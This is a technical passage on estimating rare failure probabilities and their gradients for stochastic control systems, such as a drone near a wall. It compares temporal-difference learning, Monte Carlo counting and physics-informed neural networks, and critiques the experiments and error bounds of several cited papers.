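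A policy gradient may require more than flights under a single policy, because those reveal only the sum f + gU. In the running example, the parameter is the drift speed itself, so we know how changing it affects the motion. For a real controller, we have to know g, which describes how strongly the motors act on the state, or learn it from flights with varied actions.

### How model errors grow

This method is efficient, but its risk estimate is very sensitive to errors in the model. If the drift is wrong by a fraction e, the estimate is exp(−2λ(1 + e)x), which is the true risk raised to the power 1 + e. A given error therefore distorts the estimate more when the failure is rarer. The table shows the estimated risk as a multiple of the true risk in the running example.

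| Error in the model | At 3 metres (risk 0.0025) | At 5 metres (risk 0.000045) |
|---|---|---|
| Drift 10% too low | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Drift 10% too high | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Noise σ 10% too large | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| Noise σ 10% too small | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Wall assumed 0.1 metres too near | 1.2 | 1.2 |

For a risk of one in a billion, underestimating the drift by 10% makes the estimated risk eight times too high. An error of 5 centimetres in the wall's position changes the estimate by 10%, however far away the wall is. In practice the failure boundary may be uncertain, for example if it is the load at which a part breaks.

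Simulation-based methods have the same weakness. Importance sampling gives the running example's risk from a single run, but that run's weight, exp(−2λx), depends on the same λ. Counting failures in a simulator only shows how often the simulated drone fails. Of the methods so far, only counting real failures avoids this error.

How much an error in the drift matters depends on how the estimate is used. If the estimate is 10% too low, the calculated risk still falls with distance, so a controller that only has to pick the safer direction will choose correctly. Keeping the risk below 1% requires a distance of 2.30 metres, but the low estimate gives 2.56, which is safe but about a quarter of a metre more than necessary. An estimate that is 10% too high gives 2.09 metres, where the true risk is 1.5%.

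More samples reduce errors in the estimated drift only in the region where they are taken. Suppose that within a metre of the wall, the air pulls the drone towards it at 1 metre per second, and everywhere else the controller pushes it away at 1 metre per second as before. The risk from 3 metres is then 0.0098, four times the original figure. Samples taken more than a metre from the wall would look the same with or without this pull, however many there were.

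Discovering even these conditions doesn't require a crash. A flight that starts half a metre from the wall and lasts 0.01 units of time has about one chance in a million of touching it. Ten thousand such flights measure the drift there to within about 0.1, and the chance that any of them touches the wall is about 1%.

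## Temporal-difference learning from short trajectories

A drift measured far from the wall gives the wrong risk if the air moves differently close to it. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Sutton introduced in 1988, avoids this problem because it doesn't require an equation of motion or assume that the system moves the same way everywhere. It fits risk values that agree with each other across short observed movements. The easiest version to analyse is least-squares TD (LSTD), which Bradtke and Barto proposed in 1996. For a system with a limited number of states, it consists of filling in a table and solving linear equations.

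### A chain with eleven states

Suppose the drone's distance from the wall is always a whole number of metres from 0 to 10. At each step it moves one metre, towards the wall with probability 0.3 and away from it with probability 0.7. Reaching 0 is a failure, and at 10 metres the drone is safe and the run ends. An engineer who doesn't know the two probabilities can estimate the risk in four steps:

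1. Start the drone equally often at each distance from 1 to 9 metres and record where it is one step later.
2. For each distance k, calculate the share d_k of these transitions that led to k − 1. The rest led to k + 1.
3. Set the risk to u₀ = 1 at the wall and u₁₀ = 0 at 10 metres.
4. Solve the nine equations u_k = d_k·u_{k−1} + (1 − d_k)·u_{k+1}.

Each equation is the one-step identity with observed frequencies in place of the true probabilities. LSTD averages the risks at all the observed next states before comparing that average with the risk at the starting state. This largely removes the bias towards flat risk curves.

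With the true probabilities, the solution is

u_k = (r^k − r^10)/(1 − r^10), where r = 0.3/0.7

At 8 metres, the risk is 0.00093, or one failure in 1,076 runs. Estimating it to within 10% by counting failures takes about 107,500 runs. The runs average about five steps each, so they contain about 535,000 transitions, compared with the 29,200 that LSTD needs.

So few transitions are enough because the estimate of this rare failure depends only on common steps. The risk at 8 metres is roughly the product of eight ratios, one for each distance from 1 to 8 metres. Each ratio is the chance of stepping towards the wall divided by the chance of stepping away. With 29,200 transitions, each distance gets about 3,200, enough to estimate its ratio to within 3.8%. Eight independent errors of this size combine to √8 × 3.8%, or about 11%, and the exact calculation gives 10%.

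The gradient in this chain is the difference between the risks at neighbouring distances. The table shows how many transitions each method needs for a 10% error. To estimate a difference, counting uses the same number of runs from each distance.

| Quantity | True value | LSTD | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk at 8 metres | 0.00093 | 29,200 | 535,000 |
| Risk at 8 minus risk at 9 | 0.00065 | 28,800 | 2.1 million |
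| Risk at 7 minus risk at 8 | 0.00152 | 24,600 | 1.8 million |

Counting needs three to four times as much data to estimate the gradient as to estimate the risk, while LSTD needs no extra data. A drone at 9 metres can only fail by first returning to 8, which it does 30% of the time, so u₉ = 0.3·u₈. If LSTD's estimate of u₈ is 10% too high, its estimates of u₉ and of the difference between the two are also about 10% too high. With counting, the two risks have separate errors, which add up in the difference. LSTD also gets the risk and the gradient from the same transitions, since solving its equations gives the risk at every distance.

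The advantage grows quickly with the length of the chain. If the safe end is at 20 metres and the drone starts at 18, the risk is about one in five million. Reaching a 10% error then takes about 150,000 transitions with LSTD and 2.6 billion with counting.

### How the error depends on the data

The figures for LSTD come from a central limit theorem that Cheng and Weare (2024), in *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction*, prove for chains with a finite number of states. With a large number M of transitions, the error in the risk at state i is approximately normal with variance σ_i²/M, where

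σ_i² = Σ_k G(i,k)²·v_k/μ_k

The sum covers all states where a run can continue. G(i,k) is the average number of times a run from i visits k, v_k is the variance of the risk one step after k, and μ_k is the share of recorded transitions that start at k.

A run from 8 metres visits 1 metre only 0.003 times on average, but a step from there changes the risk a lot, to either 1 or 0.18. In the formula, the rare visits and large changes roughly offset each other, and most distances contribute similar amounts. The sum divided by u₈² is 292, and dividing that by 0.1² gives the 29,200 transitions.

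Cheng and Weare then derive an upper bound that doesn't contain the risk:

σ_i²/u_i² ≤ Σ_k Σ_{ℓ≠k} S(k,ℓ)/(μ_k·Q(k,ℓ)²)

Here S(k,ℓ) is the probability that a transition from k leads to ℓ, and Q(k,ℓ) is the probability that a run from k reaches ℓ before it returns to k or ends elsewhere. A rare jump from k to ℓ is hard to estimate, but it does little harm if runs can also reach ℓ in small steps, because Q is then much larger than S. In the example, the drone can reach a neighbouring distance only by a direct transition, so Q equals S. Each distance contributes 9 × (1/0.3 + 1/0.7), or about 43, and the bound is 386 for every starting point.

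Suppose the chain has n states and at least α/n of the starts are in each state. Suppose also that steps with probability at least c connect all the states, and that a jump over a distance of d such steps has probability at most C·exp(−βd²). Then Q is at least c^d, so S/Q² is at most C·exp(−βd²)/c^(2d), which stays below a fixed number for all d. There are about n² pairs of states, and dividing by μ_k multiplies each term by at most n/α, so the bound grows as n³.

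Even if the risk shrinks exponentially with n and the runs become exponentially longer, the data needed for a given relative error grow no faster than the cube of the number of states. In the drone example, the growth is closer to n² because each state has only two neighbours. The fixed number can be large if c is small. The theorem applies to large samples and does not give the number of transitions needed for the normal approximation.

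### Why the standard error analysis is too pessimistic

The usual way to bound the error in the solution of a set of linear equations is to multiply the error in the coefficients by a condition number, which measures how much the solution can change in the worst case. Cheng and Weare show that one factor of this number is at least the average length of a run from a certain distribution of starting states, divided by the length of the recorded transitions. If a run takes a million steps, this suggests that learning from single steps would require so many of them that it would save nothing compared with using full runs.

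But the worst case includes errors that can't occur in a table of observed frequencies. Suppose the table wrongly gave the drone at 8 metres a 0.001 chance of jumping straight into the wall and lowered its chance of moving to 9 metres by the same amount. The estimated risk at 8 metres would triple. But the drone never makes such a jump, so the jump's observed frequency is exactly zero. A realistic error of the same size would replace some moves to 9 metres with moves to 7, which would change the estimated risk by only 0.5%.

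More generally, the observed frequency of a transition with probability S has a variance proportional to S(1 − S). Unlikely transitions, which can do the most damage, therefore have the smallest absolute errors. *Sharp entrywise perturbation bounds for Markov chains* (2014) notes that the share of time a system spends in each state in the long run is often extremely sensitive to some transition probabilities and insensitive to others, so no bound based on a single condition number can describe both.

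### Tests with 20, 40 and 80 states

Cheng and Weare tested LSTD on chains of 20, 40 and 80 states that tend to stay near either end or in the middle. Moving between these regions becomes exponentially harder as the number of states grows. They estimated the average time until the chain reaches either end, and the probability of reaching the last state before the first. Chemists call such a probability a committor, and the risk of failing before reaching safety is one example. For each chain of n states, they generated 30,000 data sets, each containing 10n³ single-step transitions from uniformly chosen states.

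For both quantities, the relative variance of LSTD grew more slowly than n³, while the relative variance of counting grew exponentially. The errors in the simulated data sets agreed well with the central limit theorem.

Their formulas also put the probability of reaching the last state from the state next to the first one at about 0.0083 with 20 states, 0.00024 with 40 and 0.00000028 with 80. In the longest chain, counting would need nearly 9 billion transitions to reduce the error to 10%. The LSTD data sets had 5.12 million transitions, and the upper bound limits the typical error to about 10% at that size. A run from the middle of this chain takes about 24 million steps on average to reach an end, which is longer than the entire data set.

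A transition can span more than one step. In a version of the 40-state chain that moves only a fifth as often, the error was smallest with transitions of about 30 steps. In shorter transitions, the chain mostly stays where it is. Much longer ones usually continue until the run ends, and LSTD then amounts to counting failures.

These results apply to solving the equations directly. Many reinforcement-learning programs instead use each transition to move the estimated risk at its starting state a little towards the estimate at the next state. Cheng and Weare point out that this method converges very slowly when the event takes a long time to happen.

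### Sharing data between starting points

*On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (Cheikhi and Russo, 2023) explains when TD beats counting and by how much. Its introductory example is a shop that tests 100 designs for a web page. Few visitors click through to the checkout, and few of those buy anything. Counting estimates the sales from each design separately. TD estimates a single purchase rate at the checkout, using visitors from all 100 designs, and multiplies it by each design's click rate.

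They prove that with enough data, the ratio of TD's mean square error to that of counting equals a single coefficient. This coefficient is a weighted average over the later states that a run from the starting point may reach. The value averaged for each state is the share of all visits to it that come after a visit to the starting point, and states that contribute more to the error get more weight. The coefficient is small when many runs reach the same later states without first visiting the starting point.

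In a simulated process with 120 stages and five states per stage, TD estimated the value of a state with about one-fifth the mean square error of counting, and the difference between two states with as little as one-hundredth. Once runs from two starting points reach the same state, their expected futures are identical. TD uses one estimate of that future for both, so any error in it cancels when we take the difference. With counting, the error in the difference keeps growing with the length of the runs, but with TD it depends on how soon the two paths cross. TD should therefore help in estimating gradients, which measure the difference between nearby starting points.

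*On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning and its Reduction* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2026) finds the same sharing of data in a version of TD that updates its estimates in rounds, each with new samples. Eventually, its variance is no higher than that of counting. Given the same number of samples and the same initial estimates, several rounds of short runs are no noisier than one round of long runs. The paper analyses discounted rewards, which count for less the later they arrive, so its theorem doesn't directly cover the undiscounted chance of failure.

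TD has no advantage if all the runs start at the same place. When every run starts at 8 metres, every visit to another distance comes after a visit to 8 metres, and the coefficient is 1. LSTD needs 535,000 transitions from these runs, the same number as counting.

The advantage also depends on what the state includes. If the shop's records treated the checkout as a different state for each design, visitors who saw different designs would never reach a common state, and TD would do no better than counting. But if the design affects who buys at the checkout, merging these states biases the estimate. The drone has a similar problem if gusts last several seconds. What happens next then depends on the wind as well as the drone's position, so the state must include both, which leaves fewer transitions for each state.

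### Replacing the table with a neural network

A table is practical only for small systems. For a drone with six coordinates, LSTD would need many transitions from each of the 64 million grid points. A neural network can instead calculate the risk from the coordinates and generalise between similar states.

Strahan and colleagues train such a network on pairs of short simulations from each starting state. They first used it to estimate the chance that a particle moving at random in a landscape with several valleys reaches one valley before another. To make the task harder, they rolled up the two-dimensional landscape in three dimensions, so that points on neighbouring layers were close together in space but far apart for the particle. As they tightened the roll, a table that grouped nearby points into 300 clusters became less accurate, while the network stayed accurate.

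They also compared short simulations with training on the differential equation for the same probability, which requires no simulations if the drift and noise are known. On a smooth landscape, training on the equation gave slightly smaller errors. After they added small ripples that hardly changed the true probabilities, it often got stuck at poor solutions. Simulations of 100 steps averaged over the ripples and still gave good results.

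Strahan and colleagues' most demanding test used a simplified model of the stratosphere with 75 variables. In winter, strong winds usually circle the North Pole, but about once every two years they weaken or break up. The stratosphere then warms by about 50°C within days, which can affect weather at the surface for up to three months. In the model, the average wait for such an event is more than 1,000 days, but each training simulation lasted only ten. The team began with 50,000 pairs and added 22,000 more in each of ten rounds, choosing starting points where the network's predictions were least consistent. The predictions agreed well with a reference simulation of 500,000 days when averaged over states with similar predicted chances.

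However, the 270,000 pairs add up to 5.4 million simulated days, more than ten times the length of the reference simulation. The test shows that ten-day simulations can be used to estimate the probability of an event that takes years to develop, but they saved no computation here. They should do better for rarer events, and many of them can run at the same time, whereas the steps of one long simulation must run in order.

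Their error measures for the probability are also absolute, so a network can do well by them and still be wrong by a factor of ten where the true risk is one in a million. In the test on the rolled-up landscape, the added starting points were concentrated where the probability was close to one half. Cheng and Weare's guarantee of relative accuracy covers tables and doesn't extend to neural networks.

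*Nonparametric Reaction Coordinate Optimization with Histories* (2025) points out that networks usually learn from small batches of data, most of which contain few or no rare events and so give the network little useful information. Its method instead uses the whole trajectory for every update. The paper also argues that for collections of short trajectories in general, nobody knows an objective that the true probability minimises exactly. Strahan and colleagues' objective avoids this problem only because it uses paired simulations, and recorded data rarely come in pairs.

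Du and He (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis via Stochastic Optimal Control*, learn the probability from trajectories of limited length and use the estimate to choose where to sample next. They steer the simulation towards the event by adding a push proportional to the gradient of the estimated probability's logarithm. This push has the same form as the drift that makes importance sampling perfect. The steered simulations provide data near the event, which ordinary simulations lack, and Du and He report more accurate probabilities than existing methods. Steering requires a simulator, or a system that can safely be pushed towards failure.

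For molecules, *Pharos* (2026) checks a learned probability by starting many simulations from each test configuration and counting which outcome they reach first. These counts are again noisy when one outcome is very rare. To calculate how often a reaction happens, the paper counts how often the simulation crosses an intermediate boundary and weights each crossing by the learned probability that the reaction will follow.

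### Short runs must also start next to failure

The main requirement is that the short runs start everywhere, including close to the failure boundary. In the drone example, one transition in nine starts at 1 metre, and 30% of those hit the wall. The 29,200 transitions therefore contain about 970 failures, compared with about 100 in the 535,000 transitions needed for counting. The extra failures hardly matter in a simulator, but with a real drone, LSTD would cause almost ten times as many crashes as counting.

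Data from ordinary safe operation don't meet the condition. If an engineer records 1,000 complete runs from 8 metres, there is a 39% chance that none of them fails. The table then contains no transition into the wall, and LSTD estimates zero risk everywhere, just as counting does.

Cheng and Weare show the same problem on a larger scale. They repeated their tests with starting states drawn in proportion to the time the chain normally spends in each, excluding the two end states. The largest relative variance of LSTD grew exponentially with the number of states. In the 80-state chain, the states hardest to reach got only one or two of the 5.12 million starts on average. For most data sets, the equations had no unique solution.

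Strahan and colleagues found the same with neural networks. When the starting points were concentrated in the valleys of their test landscape, the network couldn't find a good solution at any simulation length they tried. Spreading the starting points more evenly improved the results considerably.

Mou and Qian (2024) prove in *Temporal difference learning adapts to incomplete coverage* that if enough runs visit a state, TD estimates its value about as accurately as counting does, even when most other states never appear in the data. As more states appear, TD can become more accurate than counting. In a simulated network of 100,000 states, TD's mean square error eventually fell to about a sixth of counting's.

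This result requires runs observed until they end, so that the data connect every observed state to an outcome. Short runs that stop while the drone is still safe may not provide this connection. Mou and Qian also prove that TD may not achieve the low variance it has with unlimited data until the rare states have appeared often enough. These states are often the ones that matter most for rare failures.

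An engineer can use existing knowledge in place of dangerous data. If the chance of hitting the wall from 1 metre is known from the drone's design, the engineer can enter it in the table and measure only the other eight distances, from which a single step can't reach the wall.

If the drone is known to move the same way at every distance, the engineer can collect all the transitions at least 5 metres from the wall, estimate a single probability and use it throughout the table. Reducing the error in the estimated risk at 8 metres to 10% takes about 27,000 transitions, almost as many as before, but none of them can end in a crash. The engineer still can't use data from far away to check whether the assumption holds near the wall.

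## Neural networks fitted to data and to the risk equation

Temporal-difference learning needs transitions that start next to the wall, because it has no other information about what happens there. An engineer who knows the system's equation of motion can instead make the estimate satisfy the risk equation everywhere, including places without data. Physics-informed neural networks (PINNs) take this approach and are trained both to fit data and to satisfy a given differential equation.

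Wang and colleagues estimate risk with a PINN, in a method called PIPE (Physics-Informed Probability Estimator). In one test, its gradient error was less than one-fortieth of Monte Carlo's.

### How PIPE works

The network's inputs are the state x, the horizon T and, if the system can vary, a parameter such as the drift speed λ. Its output p̂ estimates the risk. The network in the experiments is small, with three hidden layers of 32 units each and about 2,200 adjustable weights. Its units use a smooth function, the hyperbolic tangent, so the output varies smoothly with the inputs and software can calculate its derivatives exactly.

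Training minimises the sum of two losses. A simulator runs N trajectories from each of several starting states and records the share in which the event happens within T. The data loss is the average squared difference between these shares and the network's output.

The equation loss needs no simulations. At a separate set of points, the software calculates how far the network is from satisfying the risk equation:

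R = ∂p̂/∂T − (f + gU)·∇p̂ − ½ tr(σσᵀ∇²p̂)

This residual R is zero for the true risk, and the loss is the average of R². Wang and colleagues give both losses a weight of 1 and suggest raising the weight of whichever source is more reliable. They train for 60,000 passes.

The risk equation has many solutions, so the network also needs the boundary conditions. The loss in the paper has no separate term for them. The engineer can include them in the data loss as points with known values, or add a third loss that penalises wrong values at the boundary.

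Calculating R requires f, g and σ. PIPE doesn't estimate these from the data, so any error in them carries over to the estimated risk, however well the network is trained.

After training, evaluating the network once gives the risk for any state and horizon, and the network's derivative with respect to x gives the state gradient. If λ is also an input, the derivative with respect to λ gives the running example's policy gradient, but the experiments measure only the state gradient.

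A function can be close to the true risk and still have the wrong slope. For example, a ripple 0.003 high that repeats every 0.6 metres changes the slope by up to 0.03. It also changes the second derivative by up to 0.3, which adds about 0.15 to the residual with unit noise. The equation loss therefore penalizes ripples strongly, which helps explain why the network estimates the gradient well even though training includes no equation for the gradient.

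### What the theorems guarantee

A network fitted only to data can be wrong by any amount away from the data. The proof uses a continuous function that equals the true risk wherever there are data and differs from it more as the distance from the data grows. A large enough network can approximate any continuous function, so some choice of weights reproduces this one and fits the data as well as the true risk does.

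*A Generalizable Physics-informed Learning Framework for Risk Probability Estimation*, the 2023 version of the work, proves the same for a PINN whose equation loss covers only part of the region. The equation has to hold at all the states and horizons of interest. These results show that bad networks exist, but not that training finds them. The 2023 version notes that a PINN may do well in practice even with this partial coverage.

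If the equation loss covers the whole region, Wang and colleagues prove a bound:

largest error ≤ δ₁ + C·δ₂/σ²

Here δ₁ comes from the network's average error on the boundary and δ₂ from its average residual inside the region. The constant C depends on the region and the equation. The bound limits only the absolute error, so the relative error can still be large when the risk is small.

The constant is also enormous. In the proof it grows exponentially with the region's width, and for the one-dimensional system in the paper's experiments it is e³⁶, or about 4 × 10¹⁵. Even a residual of one in a million would give a bound in the billions, although a probability can't exceed 1. Halving the noise would raise the constant to e¹⁰⁸.

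A simpler argument gives a much better bound. If the network has residual R at some point, its one-step identity is off by Rh:

p̂(x, T) = E[p̂(X_h, T − h)] + Rh

Repeating this step until the run reaches the boundary or runs out of time adds up the residuals along the way. The largest error is at most the largest boundary error plus T times the largest residual. For a horizon of T = 10, a largest residual of 0.000001 adds at most 0.00001. The noise doesn't appear in this bound, so the dependence on σ² comes from the method of proof. Weak noise still makes training harder because the risk changes over a shorter distance. In the running example, the risk falls by a factor of e every σ²/(2λ) metres.

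Training controls the average residual, but both bounds depend on the largest one. To bound the largest residual using the average, Wang and colleagues assume that the network, its residual and the true risk change no faster than a fixed rate. A high peak then has to be wide enough to show up in the average. Making the average residual a thousand times smaller reduces the bound on the peak by only a factor of ten with one state variable, and by a factor of 2.4 with six.

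The assumption also fails at one corner of the domain in the paper's example. The probability is 1 on the boundary at every horizon and 0 inside the boundary when no time remains, so the true solution jumps where the two conditions meet. Applying the theorem would require leaving out a small area around that corner.

Finally, the theorem requires noise in every direction and known values along the whole edge of the region, including edges that exist only because the engineer had to limit the region. Far from a wall, the risk is practically zero, so the values there can be set to zero. In the paper's experiments, however, the probability of the event at the far edge is as high as 31%, and it has to come from simulated data.

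Wang and colleagues also prove that the network with the lowest loss approaches the true risk as the number of training points grows. They assume that the network is large enough to represent the true risk and that training finds the lowest loss.

### The experiments

The four main experiments use the running example with the drift reversed. The state starts up to 12 units from a boundary and drifts towards it at speed 1, with unit noise. The network estimates the chance of reaching the boundary within a horizon of up to 10. In the paper, reaching the boundary counts as a recovery because the state starts outside the safe set, but the mathematics is the same as for a failure. A formula gives the exact answer for comparison.

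In the extrapolation test, the training data cover only 40% of the region, with starting distances from 6 to 12 and horizons up to 8. They form a grid of 144 points with 1,000 trajectories each. The table shows the average absolute error over the whole region, where the true probability averages about 0.45.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Thin plate spline (a smooth surface through the data) | 0.092 |
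| Neural network fitted to the data alone | 0.015 |
| PIPE | 0.003 |

The network fitted without the risk equation did much better than the theorem's worst case, but its error was still five times that of PIPE.

The gradient test used the same training data. Wang and colleagues took finite differences of the network's output and of the Monte Carlo estimates, which again used 1,000 trajectories per point. The average error was 0.0006 for PIPE and 0.0278 for Monte Carlo. The true gradient averages about 0.08 over the region, so these errors are about 1% and 35% of it. A better step size or shared random numbers could have reduced the Monte Carlo error, though probably not to PIPE's level.

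The 2023 version gives the same error figures for PIPE, the spline and the Monte Carlo gradient, but describes different training data, with starting distances from 4 to 12 and all horizons up to 10. Neither paper explains the difference. The earlier paper also repeats the training ten times from random initial weights. The gradient error averaged 0.00069 over these runs, with a standard deviation of 0.00006, so the result depends little on the initial weights.

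Another experiment varied the drift speed λ, using training data from speeds of 0.1, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, with 10,000 trajectories per point, and tests at speeds between 0.3 and 2. The average error was 0.007, and the largest errors were at the corner where the probability jumps. Calculating the residual requires only the value of λ, so the equation loss can also cover speeds for which there are no data. This makes the network's extrapolation to twice the highest speed in the data less surprising.

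The 2023 version also applies PIPE to a pendulum balanced on a moving cart, which has four state variables. The system is safe while the pendulum stays within 60 degrees of vertical, and the horizon is at most one second. Plots show close agreement with Monte Carlo, but the Monte Carlo reference uses only 1,000 runs per point. Its typical error is up to 0.016, and 1,000 runs are too few to distinguish a risk of 0.1% from zero with any confidence. The error bound requires noise in every direction, so it doesn't apply to this system, where the noise acts only on the two velocities.

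### Were the events rare and the samples safe?

Wang and colleagues present PIPE as a way to estimate long-term risk from short-term samples of safe events. Their experiments don't test this directly.

One experiment compares PIPE with Monte Carlo in a "rare event region". The average probability of reaching the boundary there is 0.985, so the rare outcome is failing to reach it. This happens in about 1.5% of runs, six times as often as failure in the running example. PIPE had a lower percentage error than Monte Carlo at every sample size, and also beat Monte Carlo estimates smoothed by averaging neighbouring points. But these percentages are relative to 0.985, which makes errors look small even when they are large relative to the probability of the rare outcome. With 1,000 trajectories, the typical Monte Carlo error is 0.0038, which is 0.4% of 0.985 but a quarter of 0.015.

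The extrapolation data come from long runs, many of which include events. The runs extend to a horizon of 8, and the test goes only to 10. Within 8 units of time, 82% of runs from the nearest starting distance reach the boundary, and the average over the whole training region is about 11%. In the running example, by contrast, a thousand runs from 6 metres would almost certainly contain no failure.

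In truly safe data, nearly every share of failures in the data loss is zero, and the few others are mostly noise. A thousand runs from 3 metres contain 2.5 failures on average, so the estimated risk there has a typical error of 64%. The network would have to learn the risk almost entirely from the equation and the boundary conditions, which is possible because together they determine the risk without any data. The safe samples would be useful mainly for measuring the drift and the noise, a step that PIPE leaves to the engineer.

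This makes two comparisons especially relevant, and the experiments include neither. One is with a network trained on the equation and the boundary conditions alone, which would show how much the simulated data contribute. The other is with a standard numerical solver, which takes little time for a single state variable and can easily reach an error below 0.003. The case for a neural network depends on larger systems, such as the six-coordinate drone, for which a grid would need too many points.

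### Small absolute errors can be large relative errors

PIPE's average errors are small compared with the probabilities in its tests. The table compares them with the running example, where λ = 1 and the horizon is unlimited.

| Distance from the wall | True risk | Size of the true gradient | Error of 0.003 relative to the risk | Error of 0.0006 relative to the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 0.135 | 0.271 | 2% | 0.2% |
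| 3 metres | 0.00248 | 0.00496 | 121% | 12% |
| 5 metres | 0.000045 | 0.000091 | 66 times | 6.6 times |

At 3 metres, an error of 0.0006 in the gradient may be acceptable, but an error of 0.003 is larger than the risk itself. At 5 metres, the estimated gradient could easily have the wrong sign. These errors are averages from a different problem, and a network may be more accurate where the risk is low and flat. But training does little to ensure this, because both losses measure absolute errors.

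If the data are spread evenly over distances between 3 and 10 metres, a network that predicts zero risk throughout that range has an average squared error only 0.0000002 higher than one that predicts the true risk. An error of 0.003 adds 0.000009, about forty times as much. Small improvements near the wall therefore reduce the average squared error far more than getting the low risks right. Zero also satisfies the risk equation exactly, so only the join between zero and the true curve near the wall adds to the equation loss.

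The residual also has to be tiny. If it has the same value everywhere, it can be at most 0.000025 to keep the error below 10% at 3 metres over a horizon of 10. The equation loss, which squares the residual, would have to be below one billionth. At 5 metres, the residual would have to be more than fifty times smaller.

A larger network or longer training may not be enough to remove the error. In the 2023 tests, PIPE's average error fell from 0.0048 with one hidden layer to 0.0027 with two, but was no lower with three or four. Wang, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Physics-Informed Representation and Learning*, found a similar limit with a PINN for a control problem. Its error was 5.3% after 20,000 training passes and 4.8% after 60,000. Using 24 times as many points for the equation loss lowered the error only from 5.5% to 5.0%.

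### Learning the logarithm of the risk

One remedy is to change what the network has to learn. The running example has an exact solution of this kind. Reversing the drift multiplies the chance of reaching the boundary by exp(2λx), so the risk with the drift pointing away from the wall is

p(x, T) = exp(−2λx) · F(x, T)

where F is the probability that PIPE estimates in its experiments. A network that gives F to within 0.003 therefore gives p to within 0.3% at 3 metres, because F is almost 1 there for a horizon of 10. The network and its error are the same as before, but the formula now accounts for the rapid fall in the risk. The gradient is about as accurate, since its error also shrinks by the factor exp(−2λx).

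For a general system, nobody knows this factor in advance. The network can instead learn V = −log p, the negative logarithm of the risk. In the running example without a time limit, V is the straight line 2λx, which is 6 at 3 metres and 10 at 5 metres. An error of 0.1 in V changes the risk by about 10% at any distance. The state gradient is then −p·∇V.

Substituting p = exp(−V) into the risk equation gives

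∂V/∂T = (f + gU)·∇V + ½ tr(σσᵀ∇²V) − ½|σᵀ∇V|²

The last term makes the equation nonlinear, but the residual is now relative to the risk. If it never exceeds 0.01, it changes the estimated risk by at most about 10% over a horizon of 10, however rare the failure is. At 3 metres, the original equation would need a residual 400 times smaller for the same accuracy.

This approach has two difficulties. Inside the safe set, the risk shrinks to zero as the remaining time does, so V grows without limit and the network can't represent its starting values. An engineer can instead start at a short positive horizon and use an approximate formula for V there. The second difficulty is that V = 0 everywhere, which would mean that failure is certain, satisfies both the new equation and the condition at the wall. The condition on short horizons has to rule out this solution.

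Simulated data need different treatment too, because a batch without failures gives an estimated risk of zero, and zero has no logarithm. The data loss can instead use the probability of the observed number of failures. If k out of N runs fail, that loss is

−k·log p − (N − k)·log(1 − p)

A batch without failures then contributes about Np, which favours a low risk without requiring it to be zero.

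Wang, Keller and colleagues use the same logarithm in the opposite direction. The lowest cost a controller can achieve satisfies a nonlinear equation much like the one for V. They make it linear by substituting V = −log φ, then train the network on φ. However, where the cost is high, φ is tiny, and a small absolute error in φ becomes a large error in the cost.

### Reducing the number of variables

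Wang, Keller and colleagues mainly address a different problem, the number of state variables. Suppose a drone moves in three dimensions near a flat wall, and its drift and gusts towards the wall don't depend on its sideways position. Its distance from the wall is then enough to calculate the risk, so the equation has one state variable instead of three.

The method searches for such features, which are functions of the state. A feature's drift and noise must depend only on its own value, and the safe set must depend only on the features. If both conditions hold, the equation for the features gives the exact risk, and a PINN can solve that equation. Many systems have no such features. If the wind gets stronger with height, for example, the distance from the wall is no longer enough to determine the risk.

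In their largest test, a system with 1,000 state variables reduces to two features, each the sum of 500 variables. Training the network took 80 seconds, while Monte Carlo sampling took about 3,000. But the network in this test estimates the cost of optimal control, and the system and cost are structured so that the two sums suffice. The test of safety probabilities reduces three variables to two, and its results are shown in plots without error figures.

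They also trained a second network to find the features automatically. For a system with three variables, the mean squared errors of the two features were 0.2 and 0.06. The features' variances over the region they used are 0.17 and 0.08, so always predicting each feature's average would do about as well. The network may still have found useful features, since a rescaled version of a feature would be just as useful. An appendix gives errors below 0.4%, apparently by a different measure.

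### Taking the equation of motion as an input

PIPE can handle a change in the drift speed because λ is one of its inputs. It can handle a change in the drift's shape, such as a drift that grows near the wall, only if a fixed list of numbers describes that shape. Wang, Romagnoli and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Spline Operators for Risk Quantification in Stochastic Systems*, use a neural operator, a type of network that takes a whole function as input. Theirs takes the drift function and the limits of the safe set, and its output describes the safety or recovery probability at every state and horizon.

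The network outputs a set of multipliers for B-splines, which are smooth, bump-shaped curves made of polynomial pieces. Each bump covers a short interval, and adding the bumps together, each scaled by its multiplier, gives a smooth surface. The residual is faster to calculate than with an ordinary network because formulas give the derivatives directly. The engineer can also satisfy the boundary conditions exactly by fixing the outermost multipliers, which equal the values at the edges. For a risk, exact boundary conditions rule out a solution that is zero everywhere, but the surface can still fall to zero too quickly away from the wall.

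They first tested the method on a one-dimensional system whose drift varies over time as one or two random sine waves. They trained on ten such drifts and tested on ten others, comparing the results with those of a Fourier neural operator, a common design without splines.

| | Spline operator | Fourier operator |
|---|---|---|
| Average absolute error | 0.009 | 0.028 |
| Average relative error | 5.7% | 15.0% |
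| Training time | 756 seconds | 1,086 seconds |

However, the formula they use as the true answer is exact only if the drift doesn't vary over time. If a strong drift carries the state across the boundary and then back, the formula adds probability for both crossings, although only the first should count. The equation in their loss has a similar flaw, because a drift that varies over time makes the probability depend on the starting time as well as the horizon. The table therefore shows how closely the two networks reproduce the formula, which can differ from the true probability.

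The second test has seven connected agents, each with a position and a velocity, so there are 14 state variables. The agents are connected in a way that lets the system split into seven independent parts with two variables each. Because the safe set limits each part separately, the probability that the whole system stays safe is the product of the probabilities for the seven parts. Limits on the individual agents wouldn't split up this way.

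After training on 20 random systems, the operator produced an estimate for a new system that differed from Monte Carlo with 10,000 trajectories by 0.0074 on average. The estimate took 56 seconds, compared with 4,618 for Monte Carlo and 2,080 for a numerical solver. Training took a further 3,999 seconds, so by these figures the operator is slightly faster than the solver for two systems, even with training included. But the training data came from the same kind of solver, and the total seems to leave out the time spent producing them.

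The paper doesn't report the gradient's error for either test, and neither test focuses on rare failures. The paper also proves that a large enough spline operator can approximate the safety probability to within any chosen error, but that error is again absolute. If the true risk is one in a million, an average error of 0.0074 is more than 7,000 times that risk.

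## Learning the safest policy and its risk together

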